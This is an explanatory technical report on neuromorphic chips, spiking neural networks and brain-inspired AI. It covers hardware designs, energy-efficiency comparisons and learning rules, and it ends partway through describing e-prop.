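# Neuromorphic computing and neurorobotics: brain-inspired routes to AI and why their capabilities are hard to predict

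## What neuromorphic computing, neurorobotics and brain-inspired AI mean

Neuromorphic computing means designing computer chips, and programs to run on them, modelled on how nervous systems compute. In neurorobotics, researchers connect a model of a nervous system, or sometimes living nerve cells, to a body that senses and moves. Both fields overlap with brain-inspired AI, the wider effort to build capable machines by borrowing ideas from biology.

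Engineers know only part of how brains work. If they build a machine that copies that part, what it can do and whether anyone can predict this before it runs depend a good deal on what exactly they copied. The field's vocabulary tends to blur this, because the same word can refer to a chip, a program or a hypothetical machine as intelligent as a person.

### Neurons, computers and training

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals from many other neurons. When the combined input passes a threshold within a short time, the neuron emits a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects the next. Synapses differ in strength, so the same spike may push one neighbour close to firing and barely affect another, and some synapses make the neighbour less likely to fire. In a founding 1990 paper, *Neuromorphic Electronic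 Systems*, the engineer Carver Mead estimated that a synapse receives about ten pulses per second on average. Researchers call each arrival a synaptic event and use it as a unit of work for brain-like hardware.

The strength of a synapse changes with activity, a property called plasticity that most neuroscientists consider the basis of learning. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) credit the first mechanistic account to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps fire another, some growth or metabolic change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second.

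Artificial neural networks greatly simplify biological ones. Each unit multiplies every input x by a weight w, which represents a synapse, then adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to give the output y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). This formula leaves out spikes and the passage of time. A spiking neural network includes both, since its units keep an internal state from moment to moment and communicate by pulses.

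Most of these networks run on machines laid out differently from a brain. Conventional computers, a design that dates to John von Neumann in the 1940s, keep data and instructions in memory, do arithmetic in a separate processor, and move numbers between the two along a shared channel. Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, describe that channel as a bottleneck that has worsened as processors sped up and memories grew. A brain has no equivalent channel, because the synapse that stores the strength of a connection also applies it to the signal.

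Conventional networks also separate learning from use. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights. The usual method is backpropagation, which traces the error backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. Developers then normally freeze the weights before people use the network. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, counts this separation among the reasons to doubt that brains use backpropagation. Another is that the error has to travel back through an exact mirror image of the forward connections, but synapses generally work in only one direction. Animals learn while they act, and a machine with plasticity could do the same, so it could change after its makers had finished testing it.

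### Marr's three levels as a sorting tool

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to specify which aspects of the brain a system copies. In his book *Vision* (1982), he separated three questions, which Boza reproduces in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computational question is what the goal of a computation is and why that goal is appropriate. The algorithmic question is how the system represents its input and output, and what procedure turns one into the other. The implementational question is how the representations and procedure are physically realized. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis and have nothing to do with parts and wholes. All three questions apply to the same object.

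The silicon retina built by Misha Mahowald, an early neuromorphic device, copies the biological retina's task, procedure and physical form. The physicist Ernst Mach described the task in 1868. A point looks brighter or darker according to how its illumination compares with that of its surroundings, which he wrote as v = u − m(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²), where u is the light intensity at a point, v is the sensation of brightness there and m is a constant. Mead gave the engineering reason for this comparison, which is that an eye has to stay sensitive to changes whatever the viewing conditions. The procedure is to average the neighbourhood, giving distant points exponentially less weight, and to compare the local signal with that average. In the animal, a sheet of cells with resistive connections does the averaging. In the silicon retina, a hexagonal grid does it, with resistive elements joining each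 node to its six neighbours. A laptop program that ran the same subtraction would copy the task and the procedure but not the physical form.

Most brain-inspired work starts from one of these levels. Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's physical form, and learning rules modelled on plasticity copy its procedure. Cognitive architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R, copy the task. These programs divide thinking into jobs like holding a goal, recalling a fact and choosing the next action, and they mostly leave neurons out. Mead wanted to copy more than the physical form. He split the nervous system into elementary functions, the representation of information and organizing principles, a division close to Marr's, and held that all three had to work together.

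Brain-like machines are hard to predict because a machine can match the brain at one level, such as the behaviour of single neurons, without matching it at the next. Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* that the same neuronal behaviour can carry out different computations, and that different circuits can produce the same network activity. Knowing that a chip contains faithful silicon neurons is therefore very little help in predicting what it can do.

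### How much biology makes a system brain-inspired

Farisco and colleagues, who worked together in the EU's Human Brain Project, also give the most usable definition of the broad term. They call an AI system biologically inspired when its design includes biological constraints that make specific parts of it realistic. For example, a designer who commits to a plasticity rule that biologists have observed in real synapses can no longer use whatever rule works best.

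This makes brain inspiration a matter of degree. A system can be realistic at one level of the brain's organization, whether molecular, cellular, circuit or behavioural, and wholly artificial at another. Brains also differ between species and between individuals, so there is no single brain to copy. Any "principle of the brain" therefore reflects someone's choice, and Farisco and colleagues ask designers to state which level they chose and by what criteria.

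A brain-inspired design can fail because it leaves out too much of the brain. Many models treat the neuron as a single point, but activity in a real neuron's branches gives its synapses extra information, and leaving this out may impair a network's ability to learn representations in layers. Some networks that lack short-term plasticity or the rhythmic activity of cortex give too much weight to one solution and too little to the alternatives. A network may not learn a signal at all if the signal lasts longer than any of the network's memory mechanisms. Farisco and colleagues conclude that when a system fails because it lacks a feature its developers excluded at the start, the developers may not recognize the cause.

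A design can also copy too much of the brain. Spikes may be a workaround for the poor conductivity of cell membranes, a problem copper wires don't have. The gradual fading of a signal after it crosses a synapse may also be just a limitation of biology, and a machine might do better with a pulse that switches cleanly on and off. Nobody has a list of which of the brain's features are essential and which are accidental. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers the branch of the field that copies the most, and it calls the question of which biological details a faithful copy needs central and unresolved.

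### Four things that people confuse

**Neuromorphic hardware** is computing hardware organised like a nervous system, typically with memory beside computation and circuits that work only when signals arrive. The definition covers only how the hardware is organised, so a neuromorphic chip may do something as simple as detecting a keyword in speech. The term is also used more loosely. In *Introducing ‘Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering’*, Indiveri (2021) recounts how it first referred to analog circuits that mimic neural ones, then spread to purely digital chips and conventional processors that simulate spiking networks. It was later applied to memristive devices (tiny components whose resistance depends on their past, as a synapse's strength does), and finally to algorithms. Sources even disagree about Intel's Loihi, which Jung and colleagues describe as mixing analog and digital signals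 and Indiveri describes as purely digital.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses **neuromorphic AI** in yet another sense. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he used it for a possible route to machines of human-level intelligence. Researchers would learn enough of the brain's basic principles to adapt them for computers, and the result would have "elements cribbed from biology" without getting all the biological detail right. Such a system would not need a special chip and could run in an ordinary data centre. Most neuromorphic hardware has no connection with general intelligence.

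**Neurorobotics** is the study and construction of physical or simulated robots controlled by models of nervous systems or by living neurons. Its distinguishing feature is a closed loop, in which the robot's actions change what it senses next, so the model has to handle the effects of its own output. Researchers have made four-legged robots walk using models of the neuron groups that drive rhythmic movement in animals, and have connected cultured nerve tissue to simulated bodies. The aim is often to test a theory about the brain, and any useful robot is a by-product.

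**Whole brain emulation** is the most literal of the four. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They distinguish emulation from simulation by considering a system whose state x changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose outputs depend on that state. A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F and f are the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Taken strictly, this definition excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow without limit, and even three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller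 than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Emulation and neuromorphic AI thus rely on different kinds of knowledge. Emulation rests on the hypothesis that a complete record of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, would be enough to reproduce how it works, even if nobody understood why the brain as a whole can think. Neuromorphic AI requires understanding some of the brain's principles, but not a record of most of its parts. Neither kind of knowledge is complete. Researchers have full wiring maps, or connectomes, of adult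 fruit-fly brains, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 no method had recorded the activity of a whole brain of any species at the resolution of single neurons and single spikes.

### Two borderline cases

By these definitions, an ordinary deep network is roughly "brain-inspired in origin". It typically runs on a GPU, a graphics processor that does thousands of small calculations at once and is not neuromorphic hardware. The network's units, non-linear responses and layers come from neuroscience, and networks for image recognition borrowed further from the visual system. But it omits most of the brain's variety of cells, and Etter notes that its units typically ignore the division between neurons that excite and neurons that inhibit. Biology places few constraints on its designers, who can drop any borrowed feature that gets in the way. Farisco and colleagues trace most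 of the principles to early neural-network models and the recent growth mainly to more data and specialised hardware.

It is less clear whether such a network could count as neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense. As examples of what science already knew about the brain, he said that it is a neural network, learns by reinforcement (from reward and penalty) and has a hierarchical structure. Today's large language models are neural networks with many layers, and their developers commonly tune them by reinforcement. On a loose reading, any sufficiently general descendant of these models would therefore qualify, and the term would no longer describe a separate route to AI. Bostrom also wrote of "a few more basic principles that we still need to discover", which supports a narrower reading in which the term fits only systems whose success depends on something newly learned from biology. Whether neuroscience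 will speed up AI is an open question only on this narrower reading.

A spiking network on a GPU is the opposite case, a brain-like procedure on a conventional machine. Jung and colleagues report that GPUs have been the main computing resource for many spiking-network applications because they are available and adaptable, though they use more power. In the loosest of the usages that Indiveri lists, the program is "neuromorphic" but the hardware is not. If such a network classifies images accurately, that is evidence about the procedure, but it does not establish how much energy a neuromorphic chip would save on the same job. The aim of the work can't be inferred from the machine either, since a single GPU can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, which is a step towards emulation.

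### From Caltech to the large programmes

At Caltech in the 1980s, Mead started from the fact that the current through a transistor can rise exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does. He proposed computing with that physics directly instead of reducing it to ones and zeros, and coined "neuromorphic" for the resulting systems. Later designers mostly turned to digital circuits to build larger systems. In Europe, the Human Brain Project supported SpiNNaker, a machine for simulating very large spiking networks in real time, and a wafer-scale system that runs neural models faster than real time. In the United States, IBM presented TrueNorth in 2014, and Intel followed with Loihi, which it opened to outside researchers. Chinese universities developed their own chips, including Tsinghua's Tianjic and Zhejiang's Darwin series. Indiveri wrote that by 2021 only a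 small number of academic groups still pursued Mead's original approach.

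## How neuromorphic chips compute and when they save energy

Most neuromorphic chips run some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. This model keeps a nerve cell's gradual build-up of voltage and its abrupt spike, and leaves out nearly everything else. The textbook chapter Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives it from a simple circuit, in which the cell's membrane stores charge like a capacitor and slowly leaks it like a resistor. Let u be the voltage across the membrane, u_rest the voltage when no input arrives, I the incoming current and R the resistance. The time constant τ, which is the resistance times the capacitance, sets how quickly the voltage changes. Then

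τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + RI

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest and the second pushes it up. When u reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets u to a lower value. It ignores the shape of the spike because a neuron's spikes all look much the same, so their shape can't carry information.

As an example, a model neuron might have a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. *Spike-based neuromorphic computing* (Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the same gap for real neurons, which rest at about −70 millivolts and typically fire at −55. A steady current for which RI is 20 millivolts raises the model neuron's voltage to 20(1 − e^(−t/20)) millivolts above rest after t milliseconds. The voltage reaches the threshold when e^(−t/20) = 5/20, so t = 20 ln(20/5), or about 27.7 milliseconds. If the neuron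 resets to rest and starts again at once, it fires about 36 times a second. With RI at 16 millivolts, it fires about half as often. At 14 millivolts, the voltage levels off just below the threshold and the neuron never fires.

The leak also makes the neuron sensitive to timing. Suppose each incoming spike raises the voltage by 6 millivolts. Three spikes that arrive 2 milliseconds apart raise it to 16.3 millivolts, and the neuron fires. If the same three spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the voltage peaks at about 9 millivolts and the neuron doesn't fire, because most of each contribution drains away before the next spike arrives. A conventional artificial neuron that added up the three inputs would give the same output in both cases.

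Digital chips approximate the equation in small time steps. At each step, the chip multiplies the neuron's distance from rest by a constant slightly below 1 (0.951 for a 1-millisecond step in this example), adds the weights of the synapses where spikes have arrived, and compares the total with the threshold.

### The path of one spike through a chip

A nerve cell has a physical branch to every cell it signals to. Chips don't have room for that many wires, so their neurons share a communication network, and each spike travels through it as a small packet of data. In the usual scheme, address-event representation, the packet consists mainly of an address that determines where the spike goes.

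Darwin3, a digital chip from Zhejiang University, works this way. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a grid of small cores, each with its own memory and its own circuits for updating neurons. When a neuron crosses its threshold, its core encodes the spike as a packet and sends it into the network. The packet moves from node to node, and each transfer uses a request and an acknowledgement, so the two sides don't need a common clock. The receiving core looks up the weights of the synapses that the spike reaches, adds them to the stored voltages of the target neurons, and saves the results. Each addition is one synaptic event. If a neuron's voltage now crosses the threshold, the core resets it and sends out another packet.

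Neuromorphic chips are supposed to save energy because a core that receives no packets has no weights to fetch and nothing to add. Some work remains, because a digital chip that advances in steps still has to apply the leak to its neurons, and its cores have to agree on when each step ends. Gebregiorgis and colleagues point out that neurons in a brain have no shared clock. They consider the method used in Intel's Loihi, where cores wait for one another at a barrier, unsuitable for large systems, although Intel has built a system with more than a billion neurons from the chip's successor. They explain that designers keep the steps because nobody yet has a formal theory of computation for fully asynchronous systems, or design tools as good as those for ordinary digital chips.

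### What the main designs copy

The large systems differ mainly in what computes the neuron's equation. In the table, the DarwinWafer count comes from Zhu and colleagues, and the others come from a timeline in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 *Nature* review by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues. The timeline includes some systems that their makers had only recently announced.

| System | What carries out the neuron's equation | Neurons |
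|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | Software on many small digital processors | 235 million |
| SpiNNaker2 | The same, on newer chips | 5.2 billion |
| Loihi 2, in Intel's Hala Point system | Digital circuits dedicated to spiking networks | 1.15 billion |
| BrainScaleS-1 | Analogue circuits | 3.9 million |
| DarwinWafer | Dedicated digital cores on 64 linked chips | 150 million |
| NeuRRAM | Memory cells that do the weighted sums, with neuron circuits around them | 12,300 |

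SpiNNaker copies the brain's parallel layout and its messages, but it computes each neuron with an ordinary program, so researchers can change the neuron model by rewriting the software. However, its general-purpose processors use energy to fetch and decode instructions as well as to compute the neurons. Loihi 2 avoids some of this extra energy use because more of the neuron is built into its circuits. Darwin3 is between the two, with special-purpose cores that have an instruction set for describing different neuron models.

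BrainScaleS returns to Mead's idea of computing with the physics of the circuit. A real capacitor charges and leaks, so the chip doesn't have to calculate the voltage step by step. But capacitors small enough to fit on a chip in large numbers charge quickly, and a time constant of 20 milliseconds would require either a large capacitor or an extremely weak current. BrainScaleS therefore runs its neurons much faster than biological ones. This helps researchers simulate long stretches of learning, but it is less suitable for a robot, whose sensors deliver data at the speed of the outside world. Analogue circuits with the same design also differ slightly from one another.

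DarwinWafer deals with the links between chips. Designers usually enlarge a neuromorphic system by mounting more chips on a circuit board, but according to Zhu and colleagues, communication through the board is several orders of magnitude worse in speed, delay and energy than communication within a chip. They bonded 64 Darwin3 chips directly to a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. The system has 6.4 billion synapses, typically draws about 100 watts and uses 4.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic event. They also report a peak rate of 64 trillion synaptic events per second. At 4.9 picojoules per event, that rate would take about 314 watts, while 100 watts would support only about 20 trillion events per second, so the peak rate and the power figure probably describe different conditions.

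The neuron counts in the table are a poor guide to how close a machine comes to a brain. DarwinWafer has about 43 synapses per neuron, compared with about 10,000 in the human brain, based on figures from Zhu and colleagues. They also mapped a mouse brain onto half the wafer and used a correlation to measure how faithfully the copy reproduced the brain's connectivity. It was 0.645 for the mouse brain and 0.896 for the much smaller zebrafish brain. Neither correlation measures whether the simulated brain can do anything a mouse or a fish can do.

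Memory devices that compute bring storage and calculation closest together. In a typical analogue version, each cell of a memory array stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage applied to a row produces a current through each cell equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a column add up on the shared wire. The total current is a weighted sum, computed without moving any weight out of its cell. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the NeuRRAM chip has 3 million such cells and that earlier neuromorphic chips lacked the computing power for a sizeable deep network.

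Even when the memory computes the sum, the neuron still uses energy. *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) compares a simulated analogue design with an estimate for a digital one and finds that the analogue design uses 12.7 times less energy per spike. However, 98% of the analogue design's energy goes to the circuits that integrate the current and compare the voltage with the threshold. The test network had only 30 hidden neurons, and its spikes didn't have to travel across a large chip.

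### NorthPole and the Peking University chip

IBM's NorthPole partly fits this report's definition of neuromorphic hardware. It places memory beside its computing units, one of the two typical features, but it runs conventional networks and doesn't spike. Kudithipudi and colleagues, who use a narrower definition, describe its functions as neuro-inspired but leave it off their timeline because neurons are not its core computing units. NorthPole's design is based on the idea that memory placement is the useful thing to copy from the brain. If that's right, much of the energy advantage is available without spikes.

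A chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is harder to classify. The team described it in "A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors" (*Science*, July 2026). Its phase-change memristors store values in a material whose resistance changes with its internal structure. According to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), the arrays that compute in memory and exploit drift in the memristors' conductance take up only 0.28 square millimetres. The chip solves neural dynamical systems, which combine a neural network with equations for how something changes over time. Solving them means repeatedly calculating a small step, checking the error and adjusting the step size.

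The best-known result is a speed-up of 50 to 478 times over Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2020. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, attributes that range to the team, which used the chip to reconstruct the surfaces of a brain. The chip produces a three-dimensional mesh of the folds in under half a second, which could help surgeons and radiologists. The figure does not measure how fast the chip would run a language model or an image classifier. Compared with other chips built for a specific purpose, Peking University reports a speed-up of 3.8 to 36 times for neural dynamics calculations. Part of the gap with the A100 therefore probably reflects how badly this kind of calculation suits a GPU. Reconstructing a brain is no evidence that the chip works like one, but the chip does resemble nervous systems in that it stores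 and processes data in the same place.

### When spikes save arithmetic

The standard argument for spiking networks starts with a count of arithmetic operations. A conventional network performs one multiply-add (a multiplication followed by an addition) for each connection. In a spiking network, each connection carries either a spike or nothing, so the chip only has to add the connection's weight when a spike arrives and never has to multiply. However, a spiking network usually needs several time steps to process one input, such as an image.

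*Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the usual formulas. For a layer with N connections, the conventional network uses N × E_mac, where E_mac is the energy of a multiply-add. The spiking network uses N × r × T × E_add, where r is the average firing rate per step, T is the number of steps and E_add is the energy of an addition. N cancels, and the spiking network uses less energy when

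r × T < E_mac / E_add

The left side is the average number of spikes that each connection carries per input. For the right side, researchers often use 4.6 and 0.9 picojoules, from a conference paper by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). The ratio is about 5.1, so spiking saves arithmetic energy if each connection carries fewer than about five spikes per input. A neuron fires at most once per step, so by this count a network that runs for five steps or fewer always saves arithmetic energy. With 10 steps the firing rate has to stay below 51%, and with 32 steps below 16%.

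These conditions are easy to meet. *Neuromorphic LiDAR-based Bird's Eye View Object Detection using Energy-efficient Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that finds objects in laser scans. One block has about 4.3 billion connections to process, runs for 13 steps and has a firing rate of 9.07%, so each connection carries about 1.2 spikes on average. The spiking version would need 4,551 microjoules for its arithmetic, 4.3 times less than the 19,720 microjoules the conventional version would need.

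The simplest formula leaves out the energy used to update the neurons. *GC-LIF* (2026) includes it by counting one multiply-add and one addition per neuron per step for the leak, the reset and the comparison with the threshold, which together use 5.5 picojoules. This extra energy matters little for a neuron with many inputs. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that runs for 10 steps at a 10% firing rate uses about 955 picojoules, against 4,600 for its conventional counterpart. With only 10 inputs and the same firing rate and number of steps, the spiking neuron uses 64 picojoules, more than the conventional neuron's 46.

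Both values also describe 32-bit floating-point numbers on a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which is well behind those used for current chips. *SpikeAD* (2026), a design for detecting small objects, uses them to stay comparable with earlier work and acknowledges that the estimate excludes memory access, data movement, routing and control. These exclusions and the choice of 32-bit numbers largely determine the result.

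### Cheaper numbers on the conventional side

Engineers often quantize a trained network, converting it to low-precision integers, before deploying it. This greatly reduces the energy that conventional arithmetic uses. *Functions to compute energy per operation on a chip*, code by V0XNIHILI that transcribes Horowitz's values, lists 0.2 picojoules for multiplying two 8-bit integers and 0.1 for adding two 32-bit integers. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit total therefore uses about 0.3 picojoules, a third of what the standard estimate assigns to one addition in a spiking network.

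Compared with this integer network, a spiking network that still added 32-bit floating-point numbers would save energy only if each connection carried fewer than about 0.33 spikes. The LiDAR network, at 1.2 spikes per connection, would use more energy. If the spiking network also switched to 32-bit integers, the limit would rise to 3 and the LiDAR network would save energy again. The number format can therefore affect energy use more than whether the chip multiplies. *PokeBNN* (2022), a paper on extremely low-precision networks, reports that a 16-bit floating-point addition uses 13 to 23 times as much energy as an 8-bit integer addition.

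Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, work out how much precision a conventional network should have when it is compared with a spiking network that conveys values by how many spikes it sends. Over T steps a spiking neuron can send anything from 0 to T spikes, so it can represent T + 1 values. A conventional neuron needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, to represent as many. Five steps therefore correspond to 3 bits. A comparison with 32 bits gives the conventional network far more precision than the spiking one and counts the extra energy this requires against it.

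This argument applies only to networks in which nothing but the number of spikes matters. If a network also used their exact timing, as the leaky neuron allows, a few spikes could convey more information, and the matching conventional network might need more bits.

### The cost of moving data

Arithmetic uses only a small part of the energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 0.15 picojoules and reading one bit from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, at about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit weight from DRAM therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation that uses it. Replacing multiplications with additions saves little of this energy, but keeping the weights near the circuits that use them can save a lot. Spiking chips keep them nearby, and so do NorthPole and the memory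 arrays.

Spikes can even increase memory traffic. A conventional network typically fetches a weight once per input, while a spiking network may fetch it again for every spike. Sending the spikes also uses energy. Each spike is a single bit, but its packet has to carry routing information as well, so Yan and colleagues use 3 picojoules per bit for each hop between cores, an average reported for the first Loihi. For a bit in a steady stream of data, they use 0.25 picojoules, from their own measurements of a different on-chip network.

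With these costs included, Yan and colleagues found that a spiking network with five steps has to keep its firing rate below 5.7% to use less energy than its quantized counterpart. This is fewer than 0.3 spikes per connection, compared with the five allowed by the standard estimate. The limit depends on the hardware they assumed, with 4-bit weights and neighbouring layers on neighbouring cores, and would be higher for a chip that uses less energy per packet than the first Loihi. They also assumed that 80% of the quantized network's activations are zero and that its chip can skip them.

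They then put firing rates from real networks into the same energy model. They tested VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, with six different step counts on each of two sets of small images. The spiking version used less energy in only one of the 12 cases, with three steps on the easier set, CIFAR-10, where it saved 1.3% and reached 82% accuracy. With five steps, accuracy rose to 92%, but the spiking network used 41% more energy than the conventional one. These energies are calculated, and no one ran the pairs on competing chips. Still, the pattern is a problem for the standard argument, because the extra steps that made the network accurate also removed the saving.

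The layout of the network on the chip can also determine whether spiking saves energy. For a network with four steps and a 10% firing rate, Yan and colleagues found that the spiking and conventional versions used equal energy when spikes crossed an average of 0.46 links between cores. This break-even distance rose to 0.67 links if the chip could keep each weight between steps. The real mappings they cite averaged 0.64 and 1.5 links, so one falls between the two limits and the other is well above both. Spiking is at a greater disadvantage when many inputs are processed together. A conventional chip that handles 64 inputs at once can fetch each weight once for all of them, which lowers the break-even distance to about 0.05 links.

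Data centres gain from such batches because they serve many users at once. A hearing aid or a small drone processes one stream of data and must respond immediately, so it can't wait for a batch to fill. If little changes in that stream, a spiking network may also do little computation. The same chip could therefore save energy in a sensor but waste it in a server.

Two other estimates show how much the result depends on the assumptions. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for spiking versions of the transformer (the network design behind most language models), compares a spiking transformer with a quantized one. The spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic but more overall once memory traffic was included. In *Joint A-SNN* (2023), the spiking network also needed slightly more energy for data movement, but it used less in total. *STEP* assumes 3.12 picojoules for each bit from a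 large cache. *Joint A-SNN* assumes 10 to 100 picojoules for 64 bits, which is at most half as much per bit, and that its conventional network uses the full 4.6 picojoules for every multiply-add. *STEP* is the more relevant estimate if quantized networks are the right comparison.

Some digital spiking chips use more than the 0.9 picojoules in the standard estimate, even though their manufacturing processes are newer. *SRAM-Based Compute-in-Memory Accelerator for Linear-decay Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) lists two of them at 1.04 and 1.5 picojoules per synaptic event. It also lists a partly analogue design on a much older process at 0.1 picojoules, and its own digital design, which has so far only been simulated, at 0.09. DarwinWafer uses 4.9 picojoules, more than the standard estimate for a full multiply-add in a conventional network. But a finished system also uses energy for memory and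 communication, so comparing it with arithmetic alone would be unfair to DarwinWafer, just as the usual comparison is unfair to conventional chips. A fair test would measure the energy both machines use on the same task at the same accuracy.

### What large neuromorphic systems still lack

Kudithipudi and colleagues are more optimistic than these calculations suggest, and several of them work for companies that make the hardware, including Intel and SpiNNcloud. They define neuromorphic computing at scale as the ability of a whole system, including its algorithms and infrastructure, to work at the size, speed and energy that complex real-world tasks require. But they acknowledge that most demonstrations so far are proofs of concept, and that it is still hard to identify which features would make neuromorphic systems more efficient than conventional accelerators.

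Beyond more neurons, the review proposes hardware that exploits sparse connections as well as sparse activity. Brains form many connections early in life and later prune a large share of them. The review also proposes systems that can rewire themselves during operation, combine different kinds of devices on one chip, and track their own energy and memory so that they can reassign them when goals change. These systems also need software to translate data from most commercial sensors, which don't produce spikes, and the field has no common format for that data.

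Kudithipudi and colleagues think the field has not yet had its "AlexNet moment". AlexNet was an image-recognition network that ran on just two GPUs, and its success in 2012 set off the rapid growth of deep learning. The researchers hope that a small neuromorphic system could have a similar effect. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, but AlexNet won a contest on a task that people already cared about, and their review reports no equivalent result. They concede that conventional engineering could reach the same efficiencies from the top down, but they believe that copying evolution's solutions will be quicker.

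They say it is hard to predict clearly what larger systems will achieve, and in the same sentence expect the outcome to be as profound as the AI revolution. They do forecast systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, but that figure describes only size, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the review that counting neurons undervalues what is distinctive about the hardware.

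## How spiking networks learn and how well they perform

A neuromorphic chip's capabilities depend on the learned weights of the network it runs. Backpropagation finds these weights so well for conventional networks that Etter still considers it the state-of-the-art training method, despite its biological implausibility. Spiking networks can't use it directly because a spike is all or nothing, and backpropagation relies on calculating how a small change in a weight would change the output.

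### Why ordinary training fails on a spike

In a spiking neuron, a weight w affects the voltage u, the voltage determines the output s, and the output affects the error L. To find how much L would change if w changed slightly, backpropagation multiplies three slopes:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂u × ∂u/∂w

The middle factor causes the problem. In *Modern Neuromorphic AI*, a tutorial for engineers, Simeone (2026) writes the output as a step function, which is 1 if the voltage exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. A step is flat on both sides, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it has no usable value. A zero slope makes the whole product zero. If the threshold is 1, a neuron at 0.99 needs only a tiny increase in voltage to fire and a neuron at 0.2 needs a large one, but both have a slope of zero, so the training program has no information about which weights are worth changing.

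### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

One way round the problem is to learn without an error signal. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse changes according to the order in which its two neurons fire. Guoqiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured this effect in cultured rat neurons in 1998. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, it may have helped cause the spike, and the synapse strengthens. If it fires shortly afterwards, the synapse weakens. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sender's. The usual rule is

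Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) when Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ) when Δt is negative

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible increase and decrease in the weight, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap between spikes grows. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, A₊ is 0.010 and A₋ is 0.012. If the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, the weight rises by 0.010 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.0061. If the sender fires 10 milliseconds after the receiver, the weight falls by about 0.0073. If it fires 60 milliseconds before, the weight rises by only about 0.0005.

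A chip can run STDP while in use because all the information the rule needs is available at the synapse. Each neuron keeps a trace, a number that jumps when the neuron spikes and then decays. When the receiving neuron fires, the chip reads the sender's trace and strengthens the synapse by an amount that depends on it. Intel's first Loihi chip supports learning rules of this kind. But STDP takes no account of any goal, so a network that uses it alone learns recurring patterns in its input whether or not they help with the task.

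### Surrogate gradients

Surrogate-gradient training keeps backpropagation and replaces the useless slope. The network still produces real spikes when it runs forward. When the program traces the error backwards, it substitutes a smooth curve for the slope of the step, such as

∂s/∂u ≈ 1 / (1 + β|u − θ|)²

where θ is the threshold and β sets how narrow the curve is. The program then updates each weight as usual, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small learning rate. With θ at 1 and β at 10, a neuron at 0.9 gets a slope of 0.25 and a neuron at 0.5 gets about 0.03, so most of the correction goes to neurons close to firing. The result isn't the true slope of the error, and nothing guarantees that following it reduces the error. It works well enough in practice to have become the standard way of training deep spiking networks directly.

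This method is poorly suited to learning on the chip during use. A neuron's voltage carries over from one time step to the next, so the program has to store the voltages at every step and then work backwards from the last step to the first. Memory use therefore grows with the length of the input, and if a sensor runs continuously, there is no last step to work backwards from. Developers normally train on GPUs instead and copy the finished weights to the chip.

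### E-prop

Guillaume Bellec and colleagues published e-prop, short for eligibility propagation, in 2020 as a way to avoid the backward pass. Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, which records how much its recent activity could have influenced the receiving neuron. For the connection from neuron i to neuron j, the trace is eⱼᵢ = ψⱼ × z̄ᵢ, where z̄ᵢ is the decaying trace of the sender's spikes and ψⱼ is the surrogate slope of the receiver. A learning signal Lⱼ then gives each receiving neuron its share of the current output error, and the weight changes by

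Δwⱼᵢ = −η Σₜ Lⱼ(t) eⱼᵢ(t)

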